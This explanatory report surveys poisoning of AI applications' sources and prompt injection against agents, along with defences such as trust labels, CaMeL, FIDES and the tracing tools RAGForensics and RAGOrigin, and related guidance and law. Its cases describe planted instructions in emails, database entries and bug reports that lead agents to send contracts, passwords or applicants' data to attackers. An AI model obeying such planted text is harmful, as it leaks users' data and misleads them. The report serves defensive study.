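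Israeli security researchers gave the name "Dark Sourcery" to a campaign that plants fake customer service contacts online. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes how fraudsters spread these contacts through posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages. A traveller who asks a chatbot how to change a flight may then get the number of a fake call centre, which asks for card details or overcharges for the change. The researchers found that fraudsters had imitated 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa and Chase. According to the report, ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews gave out false contacts in some cases. It gives no figures for how often this happened or how many people lost money.

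Google told the researchers that such misinformation falls outside its vulnerability reporting programme. OpenAI closed their report because it couldn't reliably reproduce the results. Reproducibility is a poor requirement for reports of poisoned web content. It makes sense for ordinary software bugs, which usually appear every time someone repeats the same steps, but searches and answers vary between attempts. In the Cornell Tech test, the altered page reached Co-STORM in only 61% of runs, so an engineer who tried once or twice might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

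The method was in use before it had a name. Gizmodo covered an earlier report by the security company Aurascape, which found scam phone numbers in answers from Perplexity and AI Overviews. An application can avoid much of the problem by taking a business's contact details only from that business's own website, since the business decides what its phone number is.

The third case is a Reddit group that sets out to mislead AI systems. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison, while Reddit's spokesperson calls it r/poisonai. The group had 46,000 followers in August 2026. Members posted that President Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a while, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed people who asked an AI summary stating that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The summary has since been corrected.

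The effect on a real product is documented, but it was brief and involved a single question. The headline's claim of lasting damage goes further than the evidence, because the article gives no example of a model that learned a falsehood from the group in training. The posts were an obvious joke, and one gave the vice president's age as 205. The summary kept their central claim but left out the details that made the joke obvious.

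### The Pravda network

Governments and their supporters have similar reasons to influence chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Russian disinformation. Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat its claims.

One explanation is that the network targets language models. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, call this "LLM grooming", the mass production of false stories online to change what language models write. Mind Matters, a news site, quotes their description of the network's "apparent attempts" to taint models. The researchers inferred this aim from what the sites do. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* reports a similar account from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

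Other researchers point to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. Suppose a website publishes an invented story about a corrupt official in a small town. No newspaper has covered the story because it never happened. If someone asks a chatbot about it, the search can return only pages containing the story. The chatbot would repeat the claim even if its inventors had never thought about AI.

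NewsGuard's figures don't settle the dispute. Lawfare reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories linked to Storm-1516, another Russian operation, in about 32% of NewsGuard's tests in July 2024. *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year* (Cimpanu, 2025) reports that the rate of false claims in another NewsGuard test rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Both tests used false claims that were already circulating, so they don't measure the share of everyday answers that are wrong. They also record only whether a chatbot repeated a claim, which would be expected under either explanation.

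The experiments with invented products suggest that both mechanisms can work. Luo and Chen found that models were easiest to mislead about products for which different models, when given no web pages, recommended different real brands. This resembles a data void, because the model has little knowledge to weigh against the planted page. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more apparently different sources supported the claim, but repeating one source made no difference. A network of many differently named sites would therefore have an advantage, whether or not its owners planned it.

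The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can choose subjects that nobody else has covered. Tests could help separate them. If a chatbot repeats a claim only when it searches the web, and stops once reliable pages cover it, a data void is the more likely cause. If it repeats the claim with web search switched off, the claim was probably in the model's training data.

Whether other sources cover a subject affects which defence will help. An operator can block a known network's domains, but the network's owners can register new ones, and if the network wrote every page on the subject, blocking it leaves the chatbot with no sources. In such a data void, the chatbot should instead tell the user that it found no reliable source. Fact-checkers can also publish a page for the search to return.

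Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake US think tank whose website published about 100 reports and half a million words in nine days. *The Guardian* reported it as an effort to prime chatbots to argue for Israel. A researcher who wrote about the operation found that the advertising firm behind the site received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The article gives no example of a chatbot that changed its answers as a result, so it is evidence of an expensive attempt but not that the attempt worked.

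### What moderation can check

An application that reads Reddit or Wikipedia relies partly on their moderators. Moderators and their software can remove obvious advertising, ban accounts that post together, and slow down anyone who needs many attempts. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. That reduction would still leave 80% of the exposure, and none of these figures measures what share of planted comments Reddit misses.

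Moderators also enforce the platform's rules, which don't require every statement to be true. Reddit took no action against the poison group because it considers the posts satire, which its policy allows. This makes sense for human readers, who can see the group's name and the jokes around each post, but a search snippet may include neither.

Short, plausible recommendations are especially hard to moderate. Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can't tell a planted restaurant tip from a real one by reading it, and can't ban restaurant recommendations. They may notice patterns across posts, such as a new account that praises one company in ten communities. Reddit says it will ask accounts it suspects are automated to prove that a human runs them. This would stop some bots, but a marketing employee would pass the check.

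Moderation also takes time. A search engine or agent may copy a comment before anyone removes it, much as a Wikipedia snapshot can preserve a bad edit. An agent can reduce this risk by checking that a comment is still online before citing it, or by ignoring very recent ones. But some false content stays up for years. Zhang and colleagues mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade. They also cite research showing that Reddit communities differ greatly in how well they correct misinformation.

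Most of this work falls to volunteers, who don't choose which AI companies use their pages and may not know that an agent relies on a particular thread. The agent's developer can at least find out which user-generated pages its system retrieves most often, as the Cornell Tech team did, and review those first.

### A trusted site and an unknown author

Luo and Chen point out that search engines rank a user-generated page partly on the reputation of the site that hosts it, although anyone with an account can write the text. That reputation comes from millions of past contributions, so it is some evidence about the average page but very little about a comment that a new account posted this morning.

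The same problem affects institutions known for being much stricter. The security company ZeroFox searched for a travel company's contact details and found, among the first results, a PDF with false ones on a University of Michigan shared drive. The university's name in the address didn't mean that anyone there had checked the file or knew about it.

Putting reddit.com on a list of approved sources means trusting everyone who has a Reddit account. To check a comment properly, an application would need to determine who wrote it, how old the account is, whether the author has edited the comment since others replied, and whether the author has an interest in the product being discussed. Reddit shows some of this on the page, but search snippets usually leave it out, and no platform can reliably tell whether an author has an interest in a product.

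## What can be done about poison that passes validation?

No check described so far catches every false statement or hidden instruction, so an operator has to plan for those that get through. The operator can restrict what an application can do after it reads untrusted content. When someone notices a wrong answer, the operator can trace it to the passage that caused it and remove that passage.

### Labels that stay with the content

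A trust label stays with content inside the application and records how far its source is trusted. Source validation supplies the information for the label. For example, the finance department's signed policy might be labeled "trusted" and a stranger's email "untrusted". Software outside the model stores the labels, because the model can't reliably keep instructions and data apart.

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, is a set of rules about where labelled content may go and what it may influence. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, distinguishes confidentiality rules, which keep secret information from reaching people who aren't allowed to see it, from integrity rules, which keep untrusted information from influencing actions that require trusted inputs.

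When the application combines several pieces of content, the result inherits the strictest label:

trust(result) = lowest trust of any input

readers(result) = people who may read every input

A summary that draws on a trusted contract and an untrusted email is untrusted. If finance and legal staff may read the contract, while finance and HR staff may read a salary list, only finance staff may read a text based on both.

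A model acts through tools, which are functions that do things such as send an email or change a file. Before the application runs a tool, a program compares the labels with that tool's policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two basic policies. A consequential action may go ahead only if everything that influenced it is trusted, and information may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The model can still use untrusted content in an answer. The program checks only the labels, so rewording the hidden instruction doesn't help the attacker.

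### An unverified email and a request to send a file

Suppose an employee receives an email from a supplier whose address nobody has verified. She asks her AI assistant to summarise it and then send a signed contract to Dana in the legal department. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the contract to an outside address.

The simplest design keeps one label for the whole conversation. Once the model has read the email, the program labels the conversation untrusted and won't send anything. This stops the attack but also blocks the employee's own request.

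A finer design stores the email's text in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The main model plans where to send the contract based on the employee's own words, so the recipient is trusted and the contract goes to Dana.

| Employee's request | What decides the action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send Dana the contract | The employee's words | Sent |
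| Send Dana the summary of the email | The employee's words, although the summary is untrusted | Sent, if the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message |
| Send the contract to the address in the email | The email supplies the recipient | Blocked, unless the employee approves the address |
| Do whatever the email asks | The email supplies the whole action | Blocked |

An attacker can still influence the summary. Costa and colleagues point out that an attacker could include an instruction in an email to produce an empty one. An operator could also require the body of every message to be trusted, but then the assistant could never forward a summary of an outside email.

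### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted content, such as a client's name from an email.
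3. The software that runs the plan stores each piece of information with a record of its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse the call.

A hidden instruction can change a piece of information, such as an address, but it can't add a step to the plan. The policies in step 4 deal with changed information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL in which, with the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer tasks.

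*SecureClaw* (2026) found the same trade-off on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59, although a few attacks succeeded. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test software, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

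Some of the lost tasks conflict with the basic idea of the defence. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the file's contents determine what the assistant does. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports tests in which the privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out any instruction in the file, and an attacker could exploit that plan if there were no policy checks. To complete such a task safely, the application would have to verify that the file came from someone entitled to give those instructions.

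Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the plan before it runs. Their software converts the plan into a simplified map of every path it could take and tests each path against rules, such as one that forbids untrusted content from supplying the recipient or amount of a payment. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model receives that path as an example and revises the plan. This avoids starting a long task that would fail at its last step, but because the map is simplified, the software can reject some safe plans. CaMeL's own checks still run during the task, because some facts only become known then.

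### When one agent passes text to another

Labels protect an application only if they stay attached to the data every time it is passed on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and one database entry contained a hidden instruction. The first agent collected the data from the second, then pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

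Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent knows which text it may act on. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The flaw it fixes is therefore real but was rare in this benchmark. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models.

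### FIDES

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the main model adjust its plan as it works. FIDES hides a tool's result in a variable only when reading the result would lower the conversation's trust level. A quarantined model can then answer a narrow question about the hidden text.

For example, a user asks the assistant to check her email for a meeting request and add any it finds to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the messages and can return only "yes" or "no". An attacker might cause the wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into one word. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names, and the application passes them to the calendar without showing them to the main model. The attacker can still choose the date and names, so the operator has to decide whether a false calendar entry is an acceptable risk.

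Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the number of successful attacks and the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
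| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES with policies completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four kinds, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss was intended, since many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused variable names or made needless tool calls. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

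The zero in the table depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. If the operator labelled the company wiki as trusted, an attacker with a stolen account could use it to get around the policies.

AgentDojo is also becoming outdated. *APPA* (2026), which describes a later information-flow system, leaves it out because the latest models resist its planted instructions without any defence. On a different benchmark, 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded in control runs, while none of 720 succeeded against APPA, which completed 64% to 77% of the tasks. After blocking an action, APPA suggests a permitted alternative or continues the work in a separate branch. In another test, the agent completed only 35% of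 tasks without those suggestions, and still no attacks succeeded. Much of an agent's usefulness under strict policies therefore depends on what it can do after an action is blocked.

Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES for developers in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public reports of software bugs. One report contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but FIDES labels the contents private and blocks the public comment.

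Microsoft lists several limits, including that the software trusts any data source a developer forgets to label. Also, once an untrusted item enters the conversation, the software treats everything afterwards as untrusted unless the developer removes the item. The first limit is more dangerous because nobody may notice a missing label until an attack, whereas an over-strict rule soon annoys users and someone fixes it. Treating unlabelled sources as untrusted would be safer, and Microsoft is asking developers whether to make that change.

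### Why a false fact still gets through

CaMeL and FIDES stop unwanted actions, but they don't stop an assistant from giving a false answer. The assistant can repeat the wiki's £400 hotel limit without using a sensitive tool, so CaMeL's and FIDES's policies have nothing to block.

Evaluations of these systems usually exclude such cases. In one AgentDojo attack, planted reviews recommend a particular hotel, and the benchmark counts the attack as successful if the assistant repeats the recommendation. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four systems failed on this or similar cases. It calls them the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences, because the user asked for the reviews and the assistant supplied them. That fairly describes what the defences can promise, but a traveller who books a bad hotel because of a planted review is still harmed by the attack.

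Labels can reduce this harm if the operator applies a policy to answers as well as actions. Costa and colleagues treat answers as harmless by default, but their design also allows a check on them. A company could let the assistant state spending limits only from documents that the finance department controls. For less sensitive questions, the application could show the label beside the answer, so the employee knows that the figure came from a page anyone in the company can edit. Neither measure helps if the trusted document is wrong.

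### What citations let a user check

A citation lets the user check an answer that the application can't verify. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, lists citations or direct links to source documents among its controls for generative AI. With a link, the employee can see whether the hotel limit came from the signed policy or the wiki, whether the cited page contains the figure, and perhaps who last changed it.

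If the assistant took £400 from the wiki but linked to the signed policy, an employee who opened the link would see the mismatch. If it linked to the altered wiki page, the page would show the same wrong figure, and the employee would need to know that only finance sets the limit. A citation therefore helps only users who open it, and it helps most when they can judge the source or compare it with another.

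Links to the exact passage are more useful than links to a 60-page document. Showing the editor's name, the date and the trust label beside the link would also save the user some searching. The operator has to store these details with each passage during ingestion.

### When human approval helps

An application can ask a person to approve an action that a policy would otherwise block. In Microsoft's release, the request shows the tool and the label that caused the block, and the user can approve or reject it. This lets legitimate work continue when the rules are too strict, for example when the employee does want to send the contract to the address in the supplier's email.

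Approval works best when the person can recognise a mistake from what the screen shows. Most employees can answer "Send contract.pdf to an address outside the company?" A request that mentions only an untrusted context gives them little information to judge by, and Microsoft acknowledges that its approvals are coarse. The software should show the exact recipient and file, and where each came from.

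Approval becomes less reliable when the application asks for it often. Costa and colleagues warn that people may approve requests without reading them, which they call confirmation fatigue, and that attackers may trick people into approving. Information-flow control can help because the application needs to ask only when an action would break a policy, and Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* gives this as a reason to use it. Approval is more useful for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, than for drafts that the user will read anyway.

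An employee who is asked for approval can catch the false hotel limit only if she already knows the right one. A second person in finance could catch it, but the application would have to send them the question.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the operator has to find the passages that caused it. Provenance logs record where each document came from, but not which document caused the error. Two tracing systems, developed by largely the same research team, start with the user's question and the wrong answer the user reported.

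Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the earlier system, RAGForensics:

1. It retrieves the five best passages for the question.
2. A language model reads each passage and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The system sets those passages aside and searches again.
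4. It stops when it has found five passages that don't support the wrong answer.

The team tested RAGForensics against three attacks on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, using 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and dataset. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of clean passages and missing at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. When attackers who knew the method added the correct answer to the poisoned passages, or a sentence claiming that the passage led to the correct answer, accuracy was still at least 96.4%.

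The judge model was easier to mislead in later tests. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested RAGForensics against four attacks that make an application refuse to answer. The planted passages contained instructions that led the judge to classify most of the passages as clean.

Their new system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's verdict. It takes passages in groups of five, in order of search rank, and has a model answer the question from each group. It keeps adding groups until half of those tested no longer produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen candidates, and each one gets a score:

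responsibility = (similarity + relevance + influence) ÷ 3

Similarity is how closely the embeddings of the passage and the question match. Relevance is how easily a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage. Influence is how easily that model can predict the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question. The system puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them, splits the passages into two groups by average score, and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

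The table shows how often five of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions before and after the researchers removed the passages that each system identified.

| Attack | Before removal | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 97% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 93% | 93% | 0% |

In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged no more than about 3% of the clean passages it examined. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. RAGForensics took about as long and cost about as much. RAGOrigin also worked in a store of 16.7 million passages, and it worked when the researchers added documents between the wrong answer and the investigation.

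### Reports that are mistaken or dishonest

Both systems depend on a user noticing the error. An employee who believes the £400 limit won't report it, and the company may find out only when someone audits her expenses. Regularly asking the assistant important questions with known answers would catch some errors sooner.

A wrong answer may also have nothing to do with the documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues suggest asking the model the same question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. This check correctly identified 97% of wrong answers that occurred without an attack. The check matters because RAGOrigin always divides its candidates into two groups, so it may label some passages as poisoned even when none are.

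Both systems search for passages that support the wrong answer, so they can't distinguish a planted falsehood from an honest mistake. Finding both is useful for repairs, since an outdated policy needs correcting just as much as a malicious edit, but it means a traced passage isn't evidence of an attack.

A dishonest report is a bigger risk. An attacker could report the correct limit of £150 as wrong, and the tracing system would then identify the signed policy as responsible. If the application deleted flagged passages automatically, it would remove the best evidence against the attacker's own false page. Zhang, Xin and colleagues recommend that a person check each case. In the hotel example, that should be someone in finance.

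Both systems look for text that supports one particular wrong answer, so they can't trace poison that causes random errors. RAGOrigin also handles only single questions, not conversations in which the error builds up over several turns.

### Removing the poison everywhere

Deleting the passage that caused the wrong answer is only part of the repair. An operator also has to deal with the original document and everything the application derived from it:

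1. Correct or block the original document first. Otherwise the next synchronisation may import it again.
2. Delete every passage made from the altered part, including overlapping neighbours.
3. Search for copies and reworded versions in other pages, indexes and backups. Zhang, Xin and colleagues warn that poisoned passages just below the top results can move up after the operator removes the first ones.
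4. Clear cached answers. Some applications save answers to common questions to avoid running the model again, and a saved answer doesn't change when its source disappears.
5. Check saved memory, summaries and reports for the false claim.
6. Ask the question again in several wordings.

The operator should keep a copy of the poisoned document outside the search index for investigators, along with the provenance log.

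The fourth and fifth steps are much easier if the application has recorded the sources of everything it generated. A label that reads only "untrusted" isn't enough, because it doesn't connect a saved note to the page it came from. CaMeL's record of sources would make that connection, but only within the current task. If answers have already gone out, the company may have to contact the employees who received them.

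Removal can also leave a gap. If the altered wiki page was the only one that mentioned Leeds, the assistant will have no answer, or may guess. Zhang, Liu and colleagues propose adding a correct passage written to rank well for the question, the same technique attackers use. They designed this for errors that come from the model's own training, but it would work equally well here.

### Why a trained model is harder to repair

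As Zhang, Xin and colleagues point out, a poisoned passage in a knowledge base doesn't change the parameters of the model or the search program. Once the operator removes the passage and its copies, the same model can answer correctly.

Deleting a poisoned file from the training set does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Each document slightly changes many parameters, and thousands of other documents change the same ones, so the developer has to train again without the file or return to a version saved before the file was used. If an attacker scattered poison throughout the training set, a version saved before any of it was used may have had too little training to be useful. Further training on clean text may weaken the poison's effect, but Souly and colleagues found that this happened slowly with one backdoor.

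The responsible documents are also harder to trace in a trained model than in a knowledge base. Tracing methods for trained models typically need access to the parameters or to the calculations made during training, which a company that rents a model doesn't have. For a knowledge base, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin need only its contents, the question and the wrong answer.

Poison in fine-tuning data takes less work to remove than poison in pre-training data, because the developer can return to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning. An operator who doubts a source takes a smaller risk by putting it in a knowledge base, with a label and a record of its origin, than by training a model on it.

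## What do official guidance, industry controls and law require?

Under most official guidance and industry controls, an operator should use approved sources, record provenance and screen content before storing it. An auditor can check whether the operator has done these things, but none of the documents covered here sets a limit on how much poisoned content an application may let through. Most of the documents are voluntary. The main legal duty, in the European Union's AI Act, covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply until December 2027.

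### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA wrote its guide, whose co-authors include the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guide recommends ten practices:

1. Use reliable sources and record provenance.
2. Check integrity with hashes.
3. Sign the data and every revision.
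4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt data.
7. Store data on certified devices.
8. Use privacy techniques, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Reassess the risks regularly.

The first five make it harder to plant or alter data without permission, and a company can apply them to its own travel policy. Encryption, privacy techniques and secure erasure mainly protect secrets, so they do little against a poisoned document that the operator chose to import.

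The NSA also recommends anomaly detection, to remove training data that differs statistically from the rest. In the filter tests described earlier, such methods worked better on garbled or repetitive text than on plausible false statements. The agency also recommends combining several models, in the hope that poison affects only a minority of them. This helps only if the models learned from different data, because models trained on the same Wikipedia snapshot may all have learned the same false edit.

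Poisoning can look like data drift, a change over time in the data that an application receives. The NSA suggests that gradual changes are probably drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This rule would miss much of the poison described so far. An altered hotel limit changes one answer and hardly affects average accuracy, and a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. The rule could also cause false alarms. One of the NSA's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the numbers abruptly.

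Most of the detailed advice is about training data. The NSA wants user feedback that goes into a model to meet the same security standards, but the guide doesn't discuss retrieval or prompt injection. Anyone running a RAG application would have to work out on their own that hashes should cover passages as well as files.

To classify attacks, the NSA cites the 2023 edition of a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, although NIST had released a new edition in March 2025. The taxonomy is a reference work that gives researchers and security staff common names for attacks and defences, so an operator can't pass or fail it.

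### Certificates of clean data

The NSA advises organisations to "strongly consider" requiring anyone who supplies them with a dataset or model to provide a formal certificate that it is free from known compromised data. Dataset publishers should go further and certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it.

After a fairly limited search, a supplier can honestly certify that it knows of no poison. The certificate is still useful because it commits the supplier to removing files it knows are bad. But nobody can realistically establish that a web-scale dataset contains no poison. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested learned from the equivalent of about 155 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and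 would have to read about 430,000 for a 50% chance.

The NSA considers it impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering training data, particularly at web scale, and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". It says suppliers should ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that they work. These details would be more useful than a certificate because a customer could see which attacks the supplier tested and how much poisoned data got through. However, the NSA doesn't specify a test, and a small company may have little power to insist on one.

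### OWASP's entries on poisoning and knowledge bases

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of security risks in August. Data and model poisoning fell from fourth to fifth place, and vector and embedding weaknesses, the entry on knowledge bases, fell from eighth to ninth, according to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Poisoning's lower rank is weak evidence that it has become less serious, since the drop resulted only from excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rising from sixth to third.

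OWASP also checked the ranking against recorded incidents for the first time. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. Of the 7,714 incidents collected, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incident data alone.

OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to prevent prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public vulnerability databases the incidents came from. The choice of databases may also explain it, because they are better suited to software flaws than to poisoned web pages. When researchers reported fake customer service contacts in AI answers, for example, Google treated the problem as outside its vulnerability programme.

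OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning lists ten measures, including vetting data vendors, keeping versions of datasets and testing models with simulated attacks. It also recommends thresholds for detecting abnormal outputs, but gives no values. Another measure is to store users' information in a searchable database instead of training on it, which makes poisoned data easier to remove.

For knowledge bases, OWASP recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, auditing the stored data regularly and keeping permanent logs of what the search retrieves. A company can limit its sources this way for its own policies, but not for job applicants' CVs.

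For CVs with hidden text, OWASP suggests an extraction tool that ignores formatting and detects hidden content. Only the detection would help, because a tool that just ignored formatting would extract white text like any other text.

Invicti quotes the 2026 edition's general advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The edition instead advises developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Trust labels follow the same approach and have the same weakness against false answers.

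### Controls that an auditor can check

FINOS's *Data Provenance and Source Vetting* sets stricter rules. An operator must explicitly approve each source and document its provenance before using the data for training or RAG, and must keep data from unvetted sources out of production systems. The operator must also confirm that it is allowed to use the data for the intended purpose.

An auditor can easily check whether each source has an approval on file. The rule is harder to apply to public websites. Read strictly, it forbids open web search, because nobody can vet every page in advance. But a company could comply with the wording by approving reddit.com as a single source, which would defeat the rule's purpose.

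FINOS's *Sanitisation of Ingested Data* adds a requirement to check data for malicious content and to reject, redact or flag whatever is found. It sets no minimum detection rate, so a filter that catches only 1% of poisoned content could comply. The stated aim includes data retrieved in real time, but the requirement that an auditor would assess covers only training, fine-tuning and conversion to embeddings. It therefore doesn't cover a live web page that goes straight into the prompt.

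FINOS's *Controls* partly fills this gap with a separate control on filtering the model's inputs. Another control calls for quality evaluation and simulated attacks before an application goes into production. These tests could provide evidence that the application resists poisoning if the company includes poisoned documents in them.

A draft requirement from HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' security, would have companies keep a catalogue of trusted data sources for training, fine-tuning and RAG, and review it at least twice a year. An auditor can count the reviews, but the count doesn't show whether the sources are trustworthy. An approved website could also change hands a week after a review and stay in the catalogue for nearly six months.

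### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. A provider could therefore argue that a particular measure doesn't suit its system. The Commission's summary omits "where appropriate", but the summary has no legal force.

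The article applies less clearly to a knowledge base. It uses the term "data poisoning" for attacks on the training data set, and the Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters. A travel policy in a knowledge base doesn't meet that definition. But the article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, and a planted passage becomes part of the input when the search returns it. The general duty to resist attempts to alter outputs could apply too. An employee who falsifies a page she has permission to edit is a harder case, because she may not count as an unauthorised third party.

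The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duty would probably cover a system that scores job applicants' CVs, but not an assistant that answers questions about hotel limits.

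In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that many AI agents may fall outside the high-risk category, and so outside most of the Act's duties. An email assistant could therefore handle confidential contracts without being subject to Article 15. They also argue that agents worsen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and the companies using the systems. For example, a firm that sells a CV-scoring tool may know little about the underlying model's training data or the documents its customers add.

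The EU postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028.

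Providers will have to state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to report a figure for resistance to poisoning. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, which were still being developed in 2025. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) offered a legal and technical analysis to support their development.

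### A draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a technical standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), to support the security part of Article 15. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The German standards institute DIN (2026) took public comments on the draft until 15 July, and CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

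The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data used "during inference or retrieval processes", so it covers knowledge bases. Another definition covers instructions hidden in documents, web content and retrieved information. The Act's wording on data poisoning is narrower and refers to training data, as does the draft's own statement of scope.

The draft has sections on poisoning tests and acceptance criteria, each less than a page long. CEN and CENELEC promise objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but acknowledge that no measure can eliminate the risk. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. That flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but two providers could both comply while offering very different levels of protection.

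CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the usual formal vote if the consultation is positive, and to deal with comments in the next version. If they skip the vote on prEN 18282, providers will have a standard sooner, but the first edition may contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Coverage and the missing test

The documents cover training data more consistently than live web pages or users' files.

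| Document | Training data | Knowledge bases | Live web content | User uploads | Measurable test of resistance to poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guide | Yes | General practices only | No | Only if used to train the model | No |
| OWASP entries | Yes | Yes | Under prompt injection | Yes, before storage | No |
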